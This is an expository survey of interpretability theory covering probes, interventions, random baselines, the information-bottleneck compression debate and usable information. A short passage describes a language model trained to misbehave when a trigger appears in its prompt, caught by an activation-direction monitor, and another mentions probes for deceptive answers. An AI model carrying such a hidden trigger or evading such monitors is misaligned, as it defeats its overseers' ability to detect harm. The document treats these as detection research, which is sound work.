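# Theoretical foundations of interpretable deep learning: information, causation, geometry and probability in the study of neural network internals

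## What a network computes and what an explanation of it claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of constants, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Such networks translate text, recognise images and write software. Their builders can inspect every constant, but nobody can tell from the constants why a network gives the answer it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states that people choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Interpretability research studies what happens between the input and the output.

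Much of that research is experimental, but its central concepts come from older theory. Information theory measures how much information a network's internal state carries about its input. Causal inference gives rules for experiments in which researchers change the internal state and observe the output. Geometry and topology describe how internal states are arranged in space, and probabilistic modelling treats these states as estimates of things for which the input gives only partial evidence.

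### Layers, units and weights

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) and produces another, which becomes the input of the next layer, so the whole network is the chain of functions f(x) = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …). Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit, or neuron. The unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored constant called a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A layer's activations together form its representation of the input, and a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in those activations. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the outputs on the training examples are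 from the desired ones.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Two kinds of component then add to that vector in every layer. Attention computes, for each position, how much weight to give to the other positions, and adds in a weighted sum of information from them. A small ordinary network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

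h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the initial token vector plus everything that the components have added so far, which makes it possible to study their contributions one by one.

Full access to the weights still falls short of an explanation, and two units are enough to show it. Suppose a network receives two yes-or-no facts about a sentence, coded as 1 or 0: a, the sentence is in French, and b, the sentence contains a number. The units compute u₁ = a + b and u₂ = a − b, and the output is y = (u₁ + u₂)/2. (The example omits the nonlinear step to keep the arithmetic visible.)

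| French (a) | Number (b) | Unit 1 (u₁) | Unit 2 (u₂) | Output (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

We can see all six weights, but the units are hard to interpret one at a time. Unit 1 rises for both French and numbers, which are unrelated, and unit 2 rises for French and falls for numbers, so neither unit is a French detector. The network as a whole reports French and ignores numbers, but we can see this only by adding the two units, which cancels b. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can do this algebra by hand, and nobody tells us in advance what a and b mean.

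Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they are common in real networks. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share units. But the example mixes two features across two units, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others that such mixing can arise even when there are enough units for every feature. Another reason to expect mixing in the residual stream is that no operation there treats individual coordinates as special, so a network that stored its features along rotated axes would work just as well.

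### Information in bits

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set out to describe the transmission of messages through noisy channels, and interpretability researchers borrow the quantities that grew out of that work. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The mutual information between X and another variable T is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces the uncertainty about X:

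I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X|T) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once T is known. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) show that the mutual information between X and T is symmetric and is zero exactly when they are independent.

If the four kinds of sentence are equally frequent in the two-unit network's input, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a sentence is French. When unit 1 has the value 0, the sentence is not French, and when it has the value 2, the sentence is French. Half the time the value is 1, and French and not-French are then equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, so I(a;u₁) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The mutual information rises to 1 bit when both units are known, because together they determine whether the sentence is French.

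By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), whether the processing of Y is deterministic or random. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before it, so information about the input, or about any property of the input, cannot increase with depth. In the example, the two units together carry 1 bit about numbers and the output carries none.

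*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) pairs the inequality with the fact that mutual information does not change when an invertible function re-encodes a variable. The units u₁ and u₂ determine a and b exactly, so the layer holds the full 2 bits of the input, even though the code is tangled. Two layers can therefore hold the same number of bits about a property even if it is easy to read from one and no practical decoder could recover it from the other. When researchers find a property easier to read in deeper layers, as they often do, its form or location has changed, but the network as a whole has gained no information about it.

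### Probes, interventions and random networks

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. In the example, the linear probe (u₁ − u₂)/2 recovers b without error.

An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value during a run, after which the rest of the network computes as usual. Suppose an experimenter adds 1 to unit 1 and subtracts 1 from unit 2. The probe's reading for "contains a number" goes up by 1, but the output does not change, because the sum of the units is the same. The output therefore does not depend on this feature, even though the layer encodes it.

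Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, a mean or a random sample. Replacing unit 1 with zero turns the output into (a − b)/2, so the network, which previously ignored numbers, now responds to them. An experimenter who saw only this result might conclude that unit 1's function is to suppress numbers, which is a poor description because the unit also contributes half of the output's response to French.

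Patching replaces an activation with the value it took on another input. If the input is a non-French sentence without a number, patching in unit 1 from a French sentence without a number raises the output from 0 to ½. Patching in both units raises it from 0 to 1.

All of these methods can return impressive results on a network that has learned nothing, so researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights and use the result as a random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. It takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. In the test, researchers run the method on B random networks, count how many score at least as well as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. This gives a p-value, which measures how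 easily chance alone could have produced the finding.

The test compared probes on the trained language model BERT with probes on 100 random copies of it. Probes that predict whether a film review is positive beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

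The other layers may still have the property. The words of a sentence already contain a good deal of information about its parts of speech, and much of it survives a pass through random layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) similarly suggests, for other interpretability scores, that a random network may simply preserve structure from its input. A high score on the random baseline means that the finding can be explained without learning.

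### Four claims about one layer

*The Dead Salmons* repeats a type of experiment in which a probe predicts where a place lies from a language model's activations on the place's name. It uses linear probes for latitude and longitude on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The initial token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the figure fell to about 38% after random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far larger than chance would explain.

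The result supports the claims that location can be decoded from the model's activations and that training contributed to this. Three further claims each need their own evidence: that the model uses location, that its activations are laid out like a map, and that it has inferred where the places are. Any of these could be false even though location can be decoded.

Decodability belongs to information theory, which deals with how many bits about a property a layer holds and how many of them a decoder of limited power can extract. For some purposes, decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others (2024) on a model trained to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger. A single direction in activation space separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. A monitor built on such a direction can raise an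 alarm whether or not the direction plays any part in the misbehaviour.

Finding out whether the network uses a property requires causal inference, because only an intervention can separate a cause from a by-product. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) clearly shows the difference between reading a property from a network and the network using it. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in an image, which it did without error. Its tokens are patches of the image, plus one extra token from which it produces the answer. They then probed and patched the same tokens at each layer.

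In the middle layers, probes could recover the count only weakly from the image patches that contained shapes. But moving one such patch's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image, at the position of its shape, changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing their activations had no effect. Probes could read the count from the answer token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing that token's activation changed the answer only near the last layers.

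Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images on a single trained network, and they call their account of the mechanism preliminary. Patching the answer token halfway through the network had no effect, but this may be because later layers write the count into it again from the other tokens. The experiment shows that the output does not depend on that copy of the count at that depth. I would not conclude from a failed patch alone that the network never uses the count.

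The same gap shows up in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates truthful from deceptive answers about facts. The experimenters split the activations into many candidate features, intervened on groups of them, and compared the effects with those of intervening on random groups. Many of the features the probe relied on were readouts that did little to drive the behaviour.

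*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder of evidence from the causal theorist Judea Pearl to explain the limits of even a successful intervention. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in a layer predict refusal, refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, though other parts of the model may affect it too. The claim that a particular change would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt is counterfactual, and an average over many prompts does not support it.

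Claims about shape belong to geometry and topology. The activations for a feature might lie along a straight line, around a circle or on a more complicated surface, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which shape they form. Joshi and colleagues point out that a linear probe returns the single most predictive direction even when the feature occupies several dimensions, so probes trained on different data can find different directions for the same feature. For place names, a probe can score well whether the activations form a flat map, a curved one, or a loose scatter that happens to correlate with position. A clean shape also does not show that later layers use it.

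The claim that an activation is the network's estimate of a hidden cause comes from probabilistic modelling. On this view, some unobserved variable, such as the place a writer has in mind, gave rise to the words, and the network infers that variable from them. If so, the place should be decodable from the activation, but the activation should also shift as the evidence for one place or another shifts, and something in the network should reflect how strong that evidence is. As Joshi and colleagues note, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can tell from that data whether an activation is an estimate of sentiment or of topic.

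Researchers easily move from one of these claims to another. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings, and much depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

### Transparent models and faithful explanations

The transparency of a model is the degree to which a person can follow how it reaches its outputs. A short list of rules or a shallow decision tree is transparent, but either becomes unreadable if it grows large enough. The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it gives the same answers as the network it explains, on stated inputs and interventions. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, make the same distinction but use "interpretability" for the model and "trustworthiness"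 for the method that explains it.

Li and colleagues imagine two image classifiers and a reliable method that marks the pixels each one depends on. The marks fall on the object for one classifier and on the background for the other. Both explanations are faithful, but people find the first classifier easier to understand. An explanation can also be easy to understand but unfaithful. Some methods keep producing the same picture after an experimenter has randomised part of the network's weights, so the picture cannot explain what those weights do. Builders can also constrain a network to make it more transparent, though this often makes it somewhat less accurate.

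Faithfulness always depends on the questions one puts to the explanation. *The Dead Salmons* makes this explicit by defining an explanation's error as an average over a declared set of questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For the two-unit network, the explanation "it reports whether the sentence is French" has zero error on all four kinds of sentence. Add the question of what happens when unit 1 goes to zero, and the explanation gets it wrong, because the output then depends on numbers as well. An account that gives the sum in unit 1, the difference in unit 2 and the way they combine gets every one of these questions right, and it is as long as the network itself.

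## Mutual information and the question of whether training compresses the input

By the data processing inequality, the layers of a network can lose information about its input but cannot add any. The inequality does not determine how much a trained network loses or whether the loss is useful. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that the loss is central to learning. They argued that a good network generalises to inputs outside its training examples because it discards whatever in the input is irrelevant to the answer. Their proposal started a dispute about whether training compresses the input at all, and much of that dispute is about how to measure mutual information.

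### The bottleneck objective

Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T a representation of X. T should keep everything that X reveals about the label, so I(T;Y) should equal I(X;Y). A complete copy of the input would achieve that, so I(X;T) should also be as small as possible. Exact solutions exist only for special families of probability distributions. In 1999 Tishby and two colleagues therefore relaxed the problem: T may depend partly on chance, and it may lose some of the information about Y. The task is then to minimise I(X;T) while keeping I(T;Y) at or above a chosen level. Putting a price β on that constraint (a Lagrange multiplier) turns the task into a single objective:

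minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The minimum is over all encoders p(t|x), the rules that give the probability of each code t for each input x.

The parameter β sets how many bits about the input are worth storing to gain one bit about the label. I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T), so if β is 1 or less, the benefit of storing information never exceeds the penalty for it, and a constant T is optimal. As β grows, the optimal T keeps more of the information relevant to the label.

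The two-unit network that reports whether a sentence is French makes a small example. Its input holds 2 bits and the label 1 bit.

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 alone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5β |
| Both units | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| The output | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |

For any β above 1, the output has the lowest score. The pair of units always scores one bit higher because it also encodes whether the sentence contains a number.

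In general the optimal encoder satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the label probabilities implied by the code t are from those implied by the input x. Two inputs that imply the same label probabilities get the same codes, however different they look.

The information plane is a chart that shows each layer as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. In the example, the pair of units sits at (2, 1) and the output at (1, 1). From the first layer to the last, the points can only move left or down. During training, each point traces a path, moving up when the layer gains information about the label and left when it loses information about the input. A curve marks the highest I(T;Y) that any encoder can reach for a given I(X;T). For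 the French detector, this curve is a straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and is flat after that. When the input only partly determines the label, the curve bends below the diagonal.

Tishby and Zaslavsky sketched a hypothetical path for a deep network on this plane and argued that it should end far to the left. A network learns from a finite number of examples, n, so the value of I(T;Y) estimated from them may be too high. The worst-case error grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is the effective number of distinct codes, about 2 to the power I(X;T). One extra bit about the input doubles K, so four times as many examples are needed to keep the same guarantee. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, but the bound does not establish this, because a network with a weak worst-case guarantee may still do well in practice.

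### Two phases in a small network

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured such paths in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, using a task with few enough inputs to enumerate. Each input was 12 binary values, one for each of 12 points on a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label was yes or no and did not change when the sphere was rotated. The network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and most units applied tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

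To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with its bin, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred over the 4,096 inputs. They did this throughout training for 50 networks, each with different random starting weights and training samples.

When the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, I(T;Y) rose in every layer during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). I(X;T) then fell over thousands of further epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting phase and the compression phase. By the end of training, the layers were close to the optimal curve.

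Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each change to the weights from a random batch of examples. Until about epoch 350, different batches gave changes in largely the same direction. After that, the differences between batches were much larger than the average change, and the weights drifted almost at random within the limits set by a low training error. They argued that this drift increases the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer is known, which is the same as lowering I(X;T).

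One of their own results complicates the link between compression and generalisation. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the labels, which looked much like overfitting.

### Bins and saturated units

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced the tanh activation function with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The estimated I(X;T) rose in every ReLU layer and never fell. The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an estimator that does not use bins.

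A single unit T = tanh(wx), with weight w, shows how this happens when the inputs ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4 are equally likely. The eight inputs carry 3 bits. For any nonzero w, each input gives a different output, so T identifies the input exactly and I(X;T) is 3 bits. I(X;T) can also be estimated by sorting T into four bins of width 0.5.

| Weight w | T for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bins in use | Estimated I(X;T) | True I(X;T) |
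|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.29, 0.38 | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

At w = 2 the unit is saturated, and all positive inputs give an output close to 1. Negative inputs give the same outputs with the sign reversed. The outputs for inputs 3 and 4 still differ by about 0.00001, and bins that narrow would recover all 3 bits. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the estimated mutual information rises and then falls, as in the two phases, while the true value does not change.

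A ReLU unit with the same inputs and bin width behaves differently. The estimate is 0 at w = 0.1 and reaches 2 bits by w = 2, where it stays, because larger weights push the positive outputs further apart. (The true value is 2 bits, since all four negative inputs become zero.)

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, stated the problem in general form. In a deterministic network, the same input always produces the same activations. If the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, then for almost any choice of weights, a finite set of inputs gives activation vectors that are all different. I(X;T) then equals the entropy of the input, so for the 4,096 patterns it is 12 bits in every layer at every epoch. If the input is continuous, I(X;T) is infinite. When they recomputed the curves for the original network with smaller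 and smaller bins, the curves converged to 12 bits. The compression in the published plots was therefore an estimation error that varied systematically with training.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause of compression, the random drift of the weights. They trained on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness of batches, and found comparable compression. The shift from consistent to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that did not compress. Random drift is therefore not a good explanation of the compression phase.

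They found that some networks generalised without compressing the input and others compressed it without generalising. Part of the original intuition was still right. When they built a task in which only some inputs were relevant, the hidden layers did lose information about the irrelevant ones. This loss occurred while the network was fitting the labels, not in a separate phase, and the total information about the input could still rise.

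### Noise and clustering

One reply is to make the network itself noisy, so that I(X;T) is finite and can change. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes this noise from noise or binning used only in the measurement. Later layers in a noisy network receive the noisy activations, so they cannot recover information that the noise has removed. If the network is deterministic and the noise or binning is only in the measurement, later layers still receive the exact values, and the information is lost only to the experimenter.

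Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit. Small amounts barely affected performance. An image classifier trained on MNIST made 50 validation errors on average without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and about 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the noise was small, the noisy networks also learned representations similar to those of the ordinary network.

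The number of samples that any good estimator needs still grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. For one of their small networks, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result.

With this method they found compression in some networks and could explain what caused it. During training, the activation vectors of inputs from the same class move closer together, until the noise makes them hard to tell apart. I(X;T) is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters still distinguishable. In the tanh example at w = 2, the four positive inputs all land between 0.96 and 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 were part of the network, these inputs would be indistinguishable, and the true mutual information would be close to 1 bit.

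Clustering also occurs in deterministic networks, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate tracks it. So the early plots recorded a real change, but it was a change in geometry. Mutual information was attractive because it does not depend on how a layer encodes things, whereas clustering does. For example, multiplying the weights into a linear hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, yet bins of a fixed width now separate more inputs. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of such linear networks that generalise identically but have different measured values of I(X;T).

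Later studies have found two phases in other networks, including some without tanh units. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained small transformers on division modulo 96 and on the multiplication table of a group of permutations. These tasks often produce grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but starts to generalise only much later. On division, training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but the network did not generalise fully until around 100,000. On both tasks, I(X;T) began to fall at roughly the same time as test performance began to improve. This evidence comes from only two tasks, and the same timing would also be expected if clustering caused both the measured compression and the better performance.

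*Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites Wickstrøm and others (2023), who reported fitting and compression in VGG16, a much larger image classifier, and found that the data processing inequality held for all but one layer. The inequality is a theorem about the network's actual layers, so the exception must come from the measurement. Spiridonov and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Geiger, which concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results.

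### An objective based on synergy

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tried to repair the theory by changing the quantity that a network should compress. Their starting point is synergy, the information that several inputs give together and none gives alone. The standard example is a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Either bit alone says nothing about the output, and both together determine it. For N input features they define synergy as

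Syn = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)]

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. In the example this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the output simply copied the first bit, it would give 1 − 1 = 0.

Their new objective is

maximise I(Z;Y) − (1/(2βN)) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)]

Here Z is the network's output, and Q is a variable built from outputs and labels that gives extra weight to pairs that occur together more often than by chance. The penalty is large when one feature, or all the features but one, would be enough to predict Q. It is meant to favour functions that depend on many features jointly, which should generalise better. In a test on image classifiers of eight depths, synergy was measured between the images and the random crops and flips used in training. Classifiers with more synergy had a smaller gap between training and test performance (a correlation of −0.79).

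Westphal and colleagues then repeated the comparison with five activation functions: tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish. With binning, the original objective showed compression only for tanh, while the new one showed it for all five. They kept binning as their main estimator because they needed estimates at many points in training and considered the alternatives too slow, but they checked the results with two other estimators. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each data point. The Gaussian copula method reshapes each variable's distribution into a bell curve and then treats the variables as jointly Gaussian.

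| Estimator | Original objective | Synergy-based objective |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Compression for tanh only | Compression for all five functions |
| Kernel density | No compression | Compression for all five functions |
| Gaussian copula | Frequent compression | Frequent compression, often reversed later |

The synergy-based result is the more stable of the two in these small networks, but it was not consistent across estimators on deep image classifiers. There, binning showed compression under the new objective, while neither of the other estimators gave a pattern that Westphal and colleagues could interpret.

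The new penalty compares only inputs, outputs and labels, and does not include the hidden representation T. A falling penalty means that the network's correct answers have become harder to predict from an incomplete input. This may be useful to know, but it does not establish the original claim that the hidden layers have discarded information.

### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, took the original question to large language models. Binning every unit is hopeless at that scale. With 30 bins per unit, even a 12-unit layer has about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible combinations, and the largest model whose training they followed has 5,120 dimensions at each token position. They used a soft-entropy estimator, which Conklin had introduced in 2025. It works like this:

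1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 reference points at random from the sphere of all possible directions.
3. Compute the cosine between the activation vector and each reference point, divide by a constant called the temperature, and convert the results into 100 positive shares that add up to 1. Nearby reference points get larger shares, and a lower temperature makes the differences sharper.
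4. Average the shares over all tokens in the sample, compute the entropy of the average, and divide by log 100 so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The mean over all layers is H(T).
5. Repeat the calculation for each group of tokens with the same label x, and subtract: I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x) H(T|X=x).

The true input at each position is all the preceding text, but most long contexts occur only once, so nobody can estimate a distribution for each. Conklin and colleagues therefore let X be the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and let Y be an equally short run of the tokens that follow. They sampled 10,000 passages of web text.

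They applied this to OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers publish copies saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose early on. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of training, while I(T;Y) held steady when the labels were single tokens. With labels of three or four tokens, both fell. The change from rising to falling came at about the time the training loss began to flatten. The pattern also appeared on two other sources of text and with 50 reference points instead of 100.

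Compression varied with model size. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model went through the early rise and then fluctuated without compressing much. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. Results from Pythia, another open model family, show that the amount of data matters too. The Pythia models were trained on less than a tenth as much text, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training.

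Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities order the models identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Quantity | Correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T), current token | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y), following token | 0.08 (not significant) |
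| Ratio I(T;Y) / I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

For the last row, they took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters had preferred, and measured how much the activations revealed about whether an answer was preferred or rejected. This correlation is the strongest, but it is hard to interpret. As Conklin and colleagues point out, the preferred answers were often more relevant or more correct, so a model that represents right and wrong answers differently would score well on both this measure and the benchmarks. Models from one family also share much of their design and data, so the 47 models amount to fewer than 47 independent cases.

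The earlier objections apply to this work in modified form. A language model computes its activations deterministically. If every context produces a different activation vector, the exact vector determines the current token, and the true I(X;T) is the entropy of the token, which training cannot change. The measured decline therefore depends on the estimator's limited resolution, which the temperature sets much as bin width did in the earlier estimates. Conklin and colleagues calculate the temperature from the number of dimensions and the number of reference points, which makes models of different widths comparable and keeps the resolution fixed throughout training. This improves on arbitrary bins, but the estimate still measures clustering, and its decline means that the directions belonging to different tokens overlap more.

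The short labels limit the claim further, because a model that stores less about the current token may store more about the rest of the passage. The better models had proportionally less information about the current token and more about the few tokens before it, which looks more like a reallocation than a loss of information about the input as a whole.

The weakest claim is that language models approach *optimal* compression. Computing the optimal curve was not feasible for current models' large vocabularies, so Conklin and colleagues used the diagonal I(T;Y) = I(X;T), which they acknowledge is generally a looser bound. The current token only partly determines the next one, so the optimal curve should bend below the diagonal, and a model's distance from the diagonal does not measure its distance from the optimum. Activations also carry information from earlier tokens that helps predict Y,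 so the diagonal is not a strict limit when X is reduced to one token.

Rare labels cause another problem. If every four-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, steps 4 and 5 would give the same value for I(X;T) and I(T;Y), and the ratio would be 1 for any network, trained or random. Conklin and colleagues warn that their four-token estimates are noisy for lack of data, and these estimates are among the closest to the diagonal. The problem affects the single-token ratio much less, and that ratio's correlation of 0.52 with performance does not depend on the diagonal being the true optimum.

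Spiridonov and colleagues use a form of usable information instead of Shannon information. They measure how well a restricted decoder can reconstruct a layer's own input from its output, and compare trained layers with random ones of the same shape. Across nine image classifiers, reconstruction generally got worse with depth, but it was better predicted by the number of directions in which the layer's input varied, relative to the number of output channels. The difference between trained and random layers varied by architecture, so at least some of what looks like learned compression comes from the shape of the network.

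## What a limited decoder can read from a layer

When a probe predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations, it is tempting to conclude that the network has worked the property out. The data processing inequality makes it hard to say what the network contributed, because no layer holds more information about the property than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, stated the problem for BERT, which turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. Different sentences almost never get the same vectors, so the vectors determine the sentence. If S is the sentence and T is a grammatical label for one of its words, then

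I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S))

The same argument applies to a copy of BERT with random weights, so mutual information cannot show what training added. Training may have made the label easier to extract, but Pimentel and colleagues knew of only one possible attempt to define ease of extraction.

### Usable information

That attempt was by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure information relative to a chosen family V of decoders, such as all linear ones. A decoder f takes an activation vector x and gives a probability to each possible label. Its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label y. Usable information is the drop in the best achievable average loss once the decoders can see the activations:

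H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that a decoder in V can achieve when given no activations. V must include decoders that ignore the activations x, so the usable information I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, I_V is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, I_V is proportional to R², the share of variance explained.

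The information a limited decoder can read from a layer differs from Shannon information. An example is the exclusive-or of two random bits a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose one layer holds a and b, and the next layer also holds their product.

| a | b | Exclusive-or | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
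| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first layer, a linear decoder computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability. Whatever the weights, s(0,1) + s(1,0) equals s(0,0) + s(1,1). Raising the score on the two inputs where the answer is 1 therefore raises it just as much on the two where the answer is 0. The loss punishes confident mistakes more than it rewards confident correct answers, so the best linear decoder always says 50%. Its loss is 1 bit with or without the activations, and the usable information is 0 bits. (A linear rule can still classify three of the four inputs correctly, so a probe can be 75% accurate on a layer with no linearly usable information.)

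One ReLU unit can compute the product, since ab = ReLU(a + b − 1). In the second layer, the exclusive-or is therefore the weighted sum a + b − 2ab. A linear decoder can bring its loss as close to 0 as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both layers. Processing can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption, which adds no Shannon information to a message but makes it readable.

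Usable information is also easier to estimate. For many decoder families of limited complexity, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n with n examples, even when the activations have many dimensions. However, every result is relative to the chosen family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that this is also true of comparisons between networks, since two representations can appear different when compared using a rigid decoder but identical when compared using a more flexible one.

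### Control tasks

The definition refers to the best decoder in the family, but a real probe learns from a finite set of labelled examples. A probe that does well may have learned the task from those labels with little help from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

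They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

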